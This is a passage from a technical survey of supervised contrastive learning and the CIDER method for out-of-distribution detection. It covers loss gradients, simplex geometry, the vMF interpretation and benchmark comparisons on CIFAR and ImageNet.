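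$$P_{ia} = \frac{e^{\mathbf{z}_i^\top\mathbf{z}_a/\tau}}{\sum_{b\neq i}e^{\mathbf{z}_i^\top\mathbf{z}_b/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{p\in P(i)}\frac{\log P_{ip}}{|P(i)|}.$$

A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 views. Each anchor has about 101 positives if there are ten equally common classes, and about nine if there are 100.

When Khosla and colleagues averaged over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside it, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

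SupCon can push an anchor away from some of its positives because, as *SINCERE* (2023) shows, the loss's denominator contains the other images of the anchor's class as well as the negatives. According to the gradient that Khosla and colleagues derive, a training step pulls the anchor toward positive $p$ with strength $(1/|P(i)| - P_{ip})/\tau$, which becomes a push when $P_{ip}$ exceeds $1/|P(i)|$. The step pushes the anchor away from negative $n$ with strength $P_{in}/\tau$.

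The loss pushes an anchor away from any positive whose share exceeds $1/|P(i)|$. Suppose an anchor has two positives with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, and its negatives are too far away to matter. With $\tau = 0.1$, the closer positive has a share of 98%, above the threshold of one half, so the loss pushes the anchor away from it and toward the other positive. This evens out the distances within the class.

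The net pull from all the positives is as strong as the total push from the negatives, so both fade once the negatives are far away.

### The simplex arrangement

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the SupCon loss reaches its minimum when all embeddings of a class coincide and the class points form a simplex centred on the origin. The theorem assumes that the classes have equal numbers of images, that the space has enough dimensions and that the encoder can place each image anywhere on the sphere.

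The best arrangement for a single batch depends on how many images of each class it contains, so no arrangement minimises the loss on every batch. Graf and colleagues therefore group the loss terms from all possible batches by the number of images that share a label, find a lower bound for each group, and show that only the simplex arrangement reaches all the bounds together.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Let $\boldsymbol\mu_1,\dots,\boldsymbol\mu_C$ be unit vectors, one per class. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

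$$0 \leq \Big\|\sum_{c}\boldsymbol\mu_c\Big\|^2 = C + \sum_{c\neq c'}\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\boldsymbol\mu_{c'}.$$

The last sum has $C(C-1)$ terms, so the average cosine between classes is at least $-1/(C-1)$. At least one pair must have a cosine this high or higher. The closest two classes can therefore never be more than

$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(-\frac{1}{C-1}\right)$$

apart. In a simplex arrangement, every pair has exactly this angle.

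| Classes | Angle between every pair | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1 |
| 3 | 120° | 2 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 9 |
| 100 | 90.6° | 99 |
| 1,000 | 90.1° | 999 |

The arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, because the $C$ class vectors add up to zero and have no other linear dependence. A projection head with 128 outputs can therefore hold the arrangement for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In 128 dimensions, at most 256 vectors can all be at least 90 degrees apart, so some pairs of ImageNet classes must be less than 90 degrees apart.

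The table also shows that there is little separation to gain when there are many classes. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already about 90 degrees apart on average, and the best possible arrangement of 100 classes increases that average by only 0.6 degrees. Its main advantage over random directions is that no two classes are closer together than the average.

### Why training stops short

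Ming and colleagues, who introduced CIDER, argue that SupCon separates the classes too little for OOD detection. Since SupCon's minimum already places the closest classes as far apart as possible, this criticism can only apply to what a network reaches in finite training. Ming and colleagues did measure an average of only 75.5 degrees between the CIFAR-10 classes after SupCon training.

One likely reason is that the loss becomes almost flat long before the classes reach the simplex. Suppose each class has already shrunk to a point, all pairs of classes have the same cosine $s$, and a batch contains $n$ views per class. The SupCon loss per anchor is then approximately

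$$\log(n-1) + \log\!\big(1 + (C-1)\,e^{(s-1)/\tau}\big).$$

Only the second part depends on the separation. The table shows its value for ten classes.

| Angle between classes | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5° | 0.0050 | 1.10 |
| 90° | 0.0004 | 0.80 |
| 96.4° | 0.0001 | 0.68 |

At the common temperature of 0.1, the last 21 degrees reduce the loss by only about 0.005, while the constant part of the loss is 4.6 for a batch of 512 images. A higher temperature would push the classes apart more strongly at this stage, but Khosla and colleagues found that lower temperatures generally gave better accuracy, until training became numerically unstable. The loss figures are only a rough guide because real classes are not single points.

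The experiments by Graf and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SupCon and compared its loss with the theoretical minimum of 824.487. The loss fell from 824.731 after 100,000 steps to 824.523 after 500,000, when it was still falling very slowly.

The architecture can also limit the angles between classes. A standard ResNet ends with a ReLU, so its features are never negative and two class means cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. Graf and colleagues applied the loss directly to these features, and the angles between the ten CIFAR-10 classes fell visibly short of 96.4 degrees. With 100 classes, the difference between 90 and 90.6 degrees was too small to notice. A projection head with a linear final layer removes this limit from the embeddings that the loss uses, but not from the penultimate features, which most distance-based detectors score.

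Graf and colleagues also proved that CE loss reaches its minimum at the same simplex arrangement if feature length is bounded. In their experiments, SupCon networks came closer to this arrangement than CE networks did, with tighter classes and more evenly spaced class means. Since the ideal arrangements for the two losses have the same shape, the difference seems to come from how training proceeds.

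### Keeping some spread within each class

Full collapse removes all differences between images of the same class, which can make the embeddings less useful for other tasks. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, calculated when it can be avoided. They study the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}},$$

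where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ pulls together different images of a class and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ pulls together only views of the same image. With $\alpha = 0$, the minimum is a simplex with one point per class. With $\alpha = 1$, it is a larger simplex in which every image has its own point, equally far from all others. Lee and colleagues prove that the minimum for any $\alpha$ lies on a path between these two arrangements.

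For $C$ classes with $n$ images each, the classes keep some spread exactly when

$$\alpha > \frac{Cn-1+E}{Cn-n+nE}, \qquad E = \exp\!\left(\frac{C}{(C-1)\,\tau}\right).$$

In practice, $n$ is the number of images per class in a batch, since the loss compares only images in the same batch. The formula gives the following minimum weights for ten classes.

| Temperature | 10 images per class in a batch | 200 images per class in a batch |
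|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.594 | 0.551 |
| 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.805 |

Low temperatures make collapse much easier to avoid, because they strengthen the repulsion between the nearest embeddings, which usually belong to the same class. Larger batches also help, especially at low temperatures, but the weight must always exceed $1/n$. Ordinary SupCon treats the second view of an image like any other positive, which gives it too little extra weight to prevent collapse. This agrees with Graf and colleagues' theorem.

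Along the path, the variance within classes and the variance between class means always add up to 1, so more spread within classes brings the means closer to the origin. But the means still point toward the vertices of a simplex. If a prototype is the class mean scaled to length one, the angle between any two prototypes stays at its maximum until the classes merge completely. So in theory, a loss can preserve variation within classes without reducing the angles between prototypes.

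Lee and colleagues confirmed the predicted variances on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and batches of 10, 50 and 200 images per class. This is encouraging because they used only 128 dimensions, fewer than their proof requires. On the training images of ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 with $\alpha = 0$ had a within-class variance of 0.014, or roughly 7 degrees between an image and its class mean. Training can evidently bring a class close to collapse, at least on the training images.

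### The first contrastive detectors

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Winkens and colleagues trained a network on the sum of the CE and SimCLR losses, then used a Mahalanobis score to detect OOD inputs. The CE loss separates the classes, while the SimCLR loss encourages features that distinguish individual images. These features may help detect unfamiliar images even if the classifier does not need them.

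CSI, from the same year, rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the rotated copies as negatives, as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary SimCLR treats all variations of an image as positives. CSI also trains a small classifier to recognise the rotation. The detector multiplies the cosine to the nearest training image by the length of the embedding, adds a term for how well the network recognises the rotation, and averages over the four orientations. Sun and colleagues estimate that training CSI on ImageNet would take three months on eight graphics cards.

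Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) asked whether a detector needs labels. Their method, SSD, trains a ResNet-50 with the SimCLR loss alone. It then clusters the normalised training features with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of $m$ centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points until the centres settle. A test input's score is its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cluster, computed with that cluster's mean and covariance.

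SSD normally fits one mean and one covariance to the whole training set, because using a single group worked best for features from the last block of the network. Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the most variance were the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions less weight, which may explain why it does not need to model each class, even when the data has many.

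When the ID data was a single CIFAR-10 class, the uniformity of the SimCLR loss was a drawback because it spreads the images of that class apart, leaving less room for OOD images. Adding a term that pulled the features toward their mean improved detection. With this term and a lower temperature, SSD reached an average AUROC of 90.0% over the ten classes, compared with 94.3% for CSI.

SSD+, the version of SSD that uses labels, replaces the SimCLR loss with a supervised contrastive loss, so it doesn't need the weight between two losses that Winkens and colleagues' method requires. The formula in the SSD paper averages over positives inside the logarithm, which Khosla and colleagues found less accurate than averaging outside it. SSD+ uses a single cluster by default, although Sun and colleagues describe it as fitting a Gaussian to each class.

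Sehwag and colleagues compare the following AUROC values. The first dataset in each heading is ID and the second is OOD.

| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | No | 90.6% | 99.6% | 69.6% | 94.9% |
| CSI | No | 89.2% | 99.8% | – | – |
| CSI | Yes | 92.2% | 97.9% | – | – |
| CE + SimCLR | Yes | 92.9% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 95.6% |
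| SSD+ with Mahalanobis | Yes | 93.4% | 99.9% | 72.1% | 98.2% |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, SSD used no labels and matched the 90.6% AUROC of a CE network with the same training budget and a Mahalanobis score. With the two datasets swapped, SSD beat the CE network by 69.6% to 55.3%. But the Mahalanobis score was a poor choice for that CE network, which reached 78.0% with MSP, so labels still helped on this harder task.

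The reported lead of SSD+ over CE + SimCLR is also uncertain. Sehwag and colleagues report averages of 92.4% for SSD+ and 91.6% for CE + SimCLR. The SSD+ average includes a score of 78.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which comes from the softmax probabilities of a small classifier trained on the SSD+ features. With the Mahalanobis result of 72.1% instead, the average would be 90.9%, slightly below CE + SimCLR. But CE + SimCLR also had an advantage, because Winkens and colleagues used a network four times as wide.

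In 2022, Sun and colleagues kept the supervised contrastive training of SSD+ but replaced its Mahalanobis score with the KNN score, and called the combination KNN+. Comparing KNN+ and SSD+ on the same SupCon network isolates the effect of the score.

| Method | Mean FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Mean FPR95, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 24.16% | – |
| SSD+ | 16.52% | 63.24% |
| KNN+ | 11.07% | 38.47% |

KNN+ also did better than SSD+ when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 the OOD set, with an FPR95 of 38.83% compared with 45.50%. KNN+ still classified more than a third of these near-OOD images as in-distribution.

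SupCon networks also did better than CE networks with the same KNN score. On CIFAR-10, SupCon lowered the mean FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07% and did better on all five OOD sets. On ImageNet, it did better on three of four sets but worse on Textures, where the FPR95 rose from 10.90% to 15.55%. But Sun and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 SupCon network for 500 epochs and the CE network for only 100. The SupCon networks also classified ID images more accurately on both datasets, so some of the improvement may come from longer training or generally better features.

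## How does CIDER train its embeddings?

SupCon's loss becomes almost flat before the classes reach their widest separation. CIDER (Ming et al., ICLR 2023) adds a loss that directly increases the separation. Each class has one prototype. A compactness loss pulls each embedding toward its class's prototype, and a dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart.

### From the vMF distribution to a softmax over cosines

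Ming and colleagues start with the vMF model, in which the embeddings of class $c$ have the density

$$p(\mathbf{z};\boldsymbol\mu_c,\kappa) = Z_d(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{z}),$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is the prototype, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\kappa \geq 0$ is the concentration. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to one over the sphere. With $\kappa = 0$ the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere.

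Let $u_j$ be the cosine between an embedding and prototype $j$. If all classes are equally common, the probability that the embedding belongs to class $c$ is its density under that class divided by the sum of its densities under all classes:

$$P(y=c\mid\mathbf{z}) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa u_c}}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa u_j}} = \frac{e^{u_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

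The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ cancels because every class has the same concentration. What remains is a softmax over cosines, with a temperature of $1/\kappa$. The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $c(i)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j/\tau)}.$$

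CIDER's compactness loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy (CE) loss, where the last layer's weight vectors serve as prototypes, but in CIDER both the embeddings and the prototypes have length one. With $\tau = 0.1$, every logit lies between −10 and 10, so the network cannot lower the loss by producing longer features.

The compactness loss also needs fewer comparisons than SupCon. Comparing the 1,024 views in a batch with 100 prototypes takes about 100,000 dot products. SupCon compares each view with every other view, which takes about a million.

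### The dispersion loss

The second loss depends only on the prototypes. For each prototype $i$, it averages the exponential similarity to the other prototypes, and it then averages the logarithms of these values over the classes:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j/\tau), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{\log m_1 + \dots + \log m_C}{C}.$$

At a low temperature, the largest exponential dominates each inner sum, so the loss mostly pushes each prototype away from the prototypes nearest to it. Ming and colleagues expect this separation to help because OOD embeddings tend to fall between ID clusters. Their example is a fox, which resembles both cats and dogs. If the fox's embedding lies halfway between the cat and dog prototypes, each additional degree between the prototypes moves it half a degree farther from both.

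$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ reaches its minimum at the same simplex arrangement as SupCon. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ is at least the average cosine between prototypes divided by $\tau$. That average cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$, and only the simplex arrangement reaches equality in both bounds.

Near this minimum, the dispersion loss pushes prototypes apart much more strongly than SupCon does. If every pair of prototypes has the same cosine $s$, the dispersion loss equals $s/\tau$, so it falls at a constant rate as $s$ falls. For ten classes at $\tau = 0.1$, widening the angles between prototypes from 75.5 to 96.4 degrees lowers the dispersion loss by 3.6 and the SupCon loss by about 0.005.

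The compactness loss would not solve this problem alone. If every embedding sits exactly on its prototype, it reduces to the same nearly flat expression that limits SupCon. CIDER therefore trains on a weighted sum of both losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIDER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}.$$

### A worked example with three classes

Suppose the prototypes of classes A, B and C lie on a circle at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and a training image of class A has its embedding at 20 degrees. The cosines between this embedding and the three prototypes are 0.940, 0.766 and −0.174. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of class A is

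$$\frac{e^{9.40}}{e^{9.40}+e^{7.66}+e^{-1.74}} = 0.85,$$

so the compactness loss for this image is $-\log 0.85 = 0.16$.

The cosine is 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, and −0.5 between A and C. The logarithm is $\log\frac{1}{2}(e^{5}+e^{-5}) = 4.31$ for A and for C, and $\log\frac{1}{2}(e^{5}+e^{5}) = 5$ for B. The dispersion loss is the average of the three, 4.54.

The dispersion loss pushes A and C away from B, and the two pushes on B cancel out. The three are therefore farthest apart with A at −60 degrees, B at 60 and C at 180. Suppose the image moves with its class and stays 20 degrees from A, on the side facing B. The following table compares the losses.

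| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Angles A–B, B–C, A–C | 60°, 60°, 120° | 120°, 120°, 120° |
| Probability of class A for the image | 0.85 | 0.99999 |
| Compactness loss | 0.16 | 0.00001 |
| Dispersion loss | 4.54 | −5.00 |
| Total with $\lambda_c = 2$ | 4.86 | −5.00 |

The dispersion loss can be negative because it is not the negative logarithm of a probability. Only changes in its value affect training.

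The example also shows a limit of the compactness loss. In the first arrangement, moving the image onto its prototype would cut this loss from 0.16 to 0.007. In the second, the loss is already almost zero at 20 degrees, so tightening the class further would barely reduce it. This may be why CIDER's classes are only slightly tighter than SupCon's on CIFAR-10, with an average angle to the prototype of 21.35 degrees, compared with 22.08 for SupCon.

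### The algorithm and its settings

Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of images and create two random views of each.
2. Compute the unit-length projected embedding $\mathbf{z}$ of every view.
3. Go through the views one at a time and move the prototype of each view's class slightly toward the view.
4. Compute both losses with the updated prototypes.
5. Adjust the weights of the encoder and the projection head to reduce the total loss.

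The third part uses an exponential moving average,

$$\boldsymbol\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\,\boldsymbol\mu_c+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}}{\|\alpha\,\boldsymbol\mu_c+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}\|_2},$$

where the update factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the old prototype remains. If a prototype lies at 60 degrees and the next view of its class at 70, the new prototype lies at 65 degrees with $\alpha = 0.5$ and at 60.5 degrees with $\alpha = 0.95$. Recomputing each class mean over the whole training set would be more exact, but Ming and colleagues consider it too slow to do often.

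| Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Projected dimensions | 128 | 128 |
| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compactness weight $\lambda_c$ | 2 | 2 |
| Batch size | 512 images | 512 images |
| Training length | 500 epochs | 500 epochs |
| Initial learning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Update factor $\alpha$ | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours $k$ in the KNN score | 100 | 300 |

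Ming and colleagues copied the learning rate, temperature, batch size and training length from SSD+, which makes the comparison with SupCon fairly well controlled. They chose $\lambda_c = 2$ so that the two loss terms start at a similar size. This holds for CIFAR-100 if an untrained network gives all images nearly the same embedding, because the dispersion loss is then about $1/\tau = 10$ and the compactness loss is about $\log 100 = 4.6$, or 9.2 after doubling. Their pseudocode sums the compactness loss over the batch without dividing by the number of images. That would make it hundreds of times larger, so they presumably averaged it in training.

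On CIFAR-100, CIDER's detection performance was relatively stable for weights $\lambda_c$ between 0.5 and 2. A learning rate of 0.1 made detection worse, and low temperatures worked better than high ones. The update factor $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the lowest FPR95 on CIFAR-100, averaged over the same five OOD sets as the main results. The main CIFAR-100 result is therefore slightly optimistic, although other values of $\alpha$ also did well.

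### How the dispersion loss reaches the network

The dispersion loss contains only prototypes, which are not trainable parameters. Ming and colleagues note that its gradient does not directly affect how the prototypes move. Any effect the loss has on training must therefore be indirect.

The dispersion loss can train the encoder because CIDER updates each prototype with embeddings from the current batch before it computes the losses. Each prototype therefore depends on the network's current weights, so the gradient can pass from the dispersion loss through the prototype and the embeddings that updated it to the encoder. The encoder then produces more widely separated embeddings for the next batch, which move the prototypes apart.

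The strength of this effect follows from the update rule. *VOLTA* gives the derivative of the step that scales a vector to length one, in *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrated classifiers. Applied to CIDER's update, it gives

$$\frac{\partial\boldsymbol\mu_c^{\text{new}}}{\partial\mathbf{z}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\|\alpha\,\boldsymbol\mu_c+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}\|_2}\,\big(I-\boldsymbol\mu_c^{\text{new}}\boldsymbol\mu_c^{\text{new}\top}\big).$$

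The matrix in brackets removes movement along the prototype and leaves only movement across the sphere. Because of the factor $1-\alpha$, a single view receives about 5% of the push when $\alpha = 0.95$ and about half when $\alpha = 0.5$.

However, each view of a class updates its prototype, and a CIFAR-10 batch contains about 102 views per class. After that many updates with $\alpha = 0.95$, less than 1% of the old prototype remains, and roughly the last 20 views make up most of the new one. The prototype is therefore closer to an average over part of the current batch than to an average over the training set.

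A CIFAR-100 batch has only about ten views per class. With $\alpha = 0.95$, about 60% of the old prototype would remain after the batch, and only the other 40% would carry a gradient. With $\alpha = 0.5$, almost all of the prototype comes from the current batch, so the dispersion loss acts at nearly full strength. This may explain why the lower value worked better on CIFAR-100. But the prototype is also noisy, because the last two views supply about three quarters of it.

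All of this requires gradients to pass through the prototype update, but the pseudocode does not specify whether they do. If the implementation treated the updated prototypes as constants, the dispersion loss would have no gradient and adding it would change nothing. Ming and colleagues found that adding it did change the results, so gradients must have passed through the update.

### Moving-average and learned prototypes

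Alternatively, the prototypes can be trainable, so that both losses update them directly. *VOLTA* derives the gradient with respect to a learned prototype for a softmax over cosines. An embedding $\mathbf{z}$ from class $k$ pulls prototype $k$ toward itself with a strength proportional to $1-\hat y_k$, where $\hat y_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. An embedding from another class pushes prototype $k$ away with a strength proportional to $\hat y_k$.

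Images that the network already classifies confidently have almost no effect on a learned prototype, so its position depends mostly on the difficult images. A prototype computed as a moving average gives an image the same weight however well the network classifies it, so the prototype stays near the middle of the class, where a distance-based detector needs it. The dispersion loss can also move learned prototypes apart without moving their embeddings, which the compactness loss then has to pull toward the prototypes.

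Ming and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10, with three training runs of each. The table shows mean FPR95 values.

| OOD set | Learned prototypes | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.17% | 3.04% |
| Places365 | 28.13% | 26.60% |
| LSUN | 5.23% | 4.10% |
| iSUN | 36.47% | 15.94% |
| Textures | 16.25% | 13.19% |
| Average | 17.65% | 12.57% |

The moving average did better overall and varied less between runs. But most of the advantage comes from iSUN, where the learned version also varied by about 9 points between runs. Without iSUN, the averages are 12.9% and 11.7%, and three runs are too few to say much about a difference that small.

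*CASE*, another method that aims for compact and separated classes, learns the class centres by gradient descent instead of estimating them from batches. Feng, Jin and Wang argue that batch estimates can be inaccurate. This concern seems reasonable for CIFAR-100, where a handful of views determines each of CIDER's prototypes. Learned prototypes keep information from many batches, so the better choice may depend on how many images of each class a batch contains.

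### Do the embeddings follow a vMF distribution?

Ming and colleagues describe CIDER as shaping the embeddings into a mixture of vMF distributions. They note that SIREN, an earlier method for detecting unfamiliar objects within images, also does this but has no dispersion loss. Whether the embeddings fit such a mixture can be tested, because the concentration of a vMF distribution determines how far its samples lie from the mean direction.

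The average cosine between a sample and the mean direction is called the mean resultant length, $A$. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale*, give an approximation for high dimensions:

$$A \approx \frac{\lambda}{1+\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\kappa}{d/2-1}.$$

CIDER's temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $\kappa = 10$. In 128 dimensions, this gives $\lambda = 10/63 = 0.16$ and $A = 0.079$, so a typical embedding would be about 85 degrees from its own prototype, which is almost perpendicular. About 95% of embeddings would lie between 75 and 96 degrees away, barely different from random directions on the sphere.

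The density peaks at the prototype, and at 60 degrees from it the density is $e^5 \approx 150$ times as high as at 90 degrees. But in 128 dimensions, a thin band at 60 degrees has only about a hundred-millionth of the surface area of an equally thin band at 90 degrees, so very few samples fall near 60 degrees. In two dimensions, the same concentration gives an average angle of about 18 degrees.

The measured average on CIFAR-10 was 21.35 degrees, or a cosine of 0.931. Solving the approximation for the concentration gives

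$$\kappa \approx \Big(\frac{d}{2}-1\Big)\frac{2A}{1-A^2} = 63\times\frac{1.863}{0.133} \approx 890.$$

The embeddings therefore cluster far more tightly than CIDER's loss assumes. A vMF distribution would need a concentration close to 900 to match them, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.001 instead of 0.1.

Even if the concentration matched, the classes might not follow a vMF distribution. Under a vMF distribution with $\kappa = 890$, about 95% of a class would lie between 19 and 24 degrees from its prototype, and almost no image would be closer than 15 degrees. A class with many images at 10 degrees and a few at 60 could have the same average cosine but a very different distribution.

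The mismatch arises because the compactness loss maximises $P(y\mid\mathbf{z})$, the probability of the class given the embedding, rather than fitting the density of the embeddings. This conditional likelihood is what Ming and colleagues mean when they call the method maximum likelihood estimation. Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of likelihood in *HYPO*, a related method for recognising known classes under changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy images. They reuse CIDER's prototype update and its vMF interpretation, and write the likelihood explicitly as the probability of the label given the image.

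A loss on class probabilities leaves much about the density undetermined. Multiplying every class's density by the same function $g(\mathbf{z})$ and rescaling by the same constant would not change the class probabilities, because $g(\mathbf{z})$ would cancel just as $Z_d(\kappa)$ does. But this common factor matters for OOD detection because it affects how many training images lie near $\mathbf{z}$.

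For example, suppose three prototypes are perpendicular to one another. One embedding has cosines of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 with them, and another has cosines of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The differences between the cosines are the same for both embeddings, so both have a probability of 99.3% for the first class. But the first embedding is 26 degrees from its nearest prototype, and the second is 60 degrees away. A distance-based detector could therefore distinguish the two embeddings, unlike a detector based on the class probabilities.

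The vMF distribution is useful for deriving CIDER's loss but describes the resulting embeddings poorly. CIDER's default detector, the KNN score, does not depend on this distribution.

### Do all classes have the same concentration?

The derivation also assumes that every class is equally tight. Peng and colleagues examined a related assumption in ProCo, a contrastive method that represents each class by a whole vMF distribution instead of a single prototype. ProCo's score for a class averages the exponential similarity over that distribution. If $X_c$ is a random embedding from class $c$, the score is

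$$q_c(\mathbf{z}) = \log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\mathbf{z}^\top X_c/\tau)\big] \approx \frac{A_c}{\tau}\,\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{z} + \text{a small remainder}.$$

All classes share the temperature $\tau$, but the cosine is multiplied by $A_c/\tau$, which differs between classes. If the concentrations grow while the dimension stays fixed, $A_c$ tends to 1 and the difference disappears. The difference remains if the concentration and the dimension are of similar size, as they often are in trained networks.

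Suppose two classes have prototypes 90 degrees apart and mean resultant lengths of 0.95 and 0.85, which correspond to average angles of about 18 and 32 degrees. At $\tau = 0.1$ the multipliers are 9.5 and 8.5. Ignoring the remainder, the boundary between the classes lies 48 degrees from the tighter class's prototype instead of 45.

Peng and colleagues found that the multipliers varied considerably between classes in networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100, ImageNet and iNaturalist datasets, in which some classes have many more images than others. Giving every class the same multiplier during training improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points on the long-tailed CIFAR datasets. The multipliers may vary less on the standard CIFAR datasets, which don't have this imbalance.

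CIDER avoids this problem because it compares each embedding with a single point per class, so the multiplier is $1/\tau$ for every class. On fixed features, choosing the class with the highest cosine was more accurate than the full vMF score in 11 of 16 comparisons, which gives some support to this simple rule.

If real classes differ in how tightly their embeddings cluster, the vMF model used to interpret CIDER's loss would be incorrect at any temperature, because no single concentration can describe every class. These differences could also affect detection, since a detector with one cosine threshold for all classes would reject more ID images from the looser classes.

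### Results on CIFAR-100

Ming and colleagues use CIFAR-100 for their main comparison because recent contrastive methods already do similarly well on CIFAR-10. The table shows the FPR95 of SupCon and CIDER with two distance scores. SSD+ is SupCon with the Mahalanobis score, and KNN+ is SupCon with the KNN score.

| OOD set | SSD+ | CIDER, Mahalanobis | KNN+ | CIDER, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 31.19% | 16.68% | 39.23% | 23.09% |
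| Places365 | 77.74% | 80.34% | 80.74% | 79.63% |
| LSUN | 79.39% | 11.07% | 48.99% | 16.16% |
| iSUN | 80.85% | 73.82% | 74.99% | 71.68% |
| Textures | 66.63% | 40.06% | 57.15% | 43.87% |
| Average | 67.16% | 44.39% | 60.22% | 46.89% |

With the same detection score, CIDER's average FPR95 is lower than SupCon's by 13.3 percentage points for KNN and 22.8 for Mahalanobis. Better classification can't explain much of this difference, because accuracy on CIFAR-100 was almost the same, at 75.35% for CIDER and 75.11% for SupCon. Random variation between training runs is also too small to explain it. Over three runs, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 46.45% for CIDER with the KNN score, with a spread of about 2 points.

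But the improvement is very uneven. LSUN accounts for about half of the total gain with the KNN score and 60% with the Mahalanobis score. Without LSUN, the average gains would be 8.5 and 11.4 points. On Places365, CIDER still classifies about 80% of the OOD images as in-distribution, and its AUROC with the KNN score is 73.43%, lower than KNN+'s 77.58%.

The average AUROC rises from 86.14% for KNN+ to 87.67% for CIDER, a much smaller change than the drop in FPR95. CIDER therefore mainly improves decisions near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and changes the overall ranking of ID and OOD images less.

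CE + SimCLR had a slightly lower average FPR95 than KNN+, at 59.62%, so CIDER's lead over the best competitor is 12.7 points. ProxyAnchor also compares embeddings with class representatives, but it learns those representatives and has no dispersion loss. Its average FPR95 was 66.03%, though it did better than CIDER on Places365, at 70.10%, and slightly better on iSUN.

On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 12.95% for CIDER, 13.66% for KNN+ and 14.56% for SSD+. CIDER's results varied by about 1.3 points between runs, so its lead over KNN+ could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues had earlier reported 11.07% for KNN+ on CIFAR-10, lower than all three figures.

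## Does separating the classes further improve detection?

Ming and colleagues call wide separation between classes the key to strong OOD detection. They argue that OOD embeddings lie between the ID clusters, so moving the clusters apart leaves more room for OOD embeddings. To test this, they measured the angles in trained networks and compared CIDER with versions that used only one of its two losses.

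### Three measures of the geometry

Dispersion is the angle between the prototypes of different classes, and compactness is the angle between ID embeddings and their own prototype. Both come from average cosines:

$$\text{Dispersion} = \arccos\Big(\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j\Big), \qquad \text{Compactness} = \arccos\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_{c(i)}\Big).$$

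A larger dispersion means wider gaps, and a smaller compactness means tighter classes.

Separability compares how far OOD and ID embeddings lie from their nearest prototype. Ming and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{OOD}}}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\text{OOD}}\max_j\,\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{x}}^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{ID}}}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\text{ID}}\max_j\,\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{x}}^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j.$$

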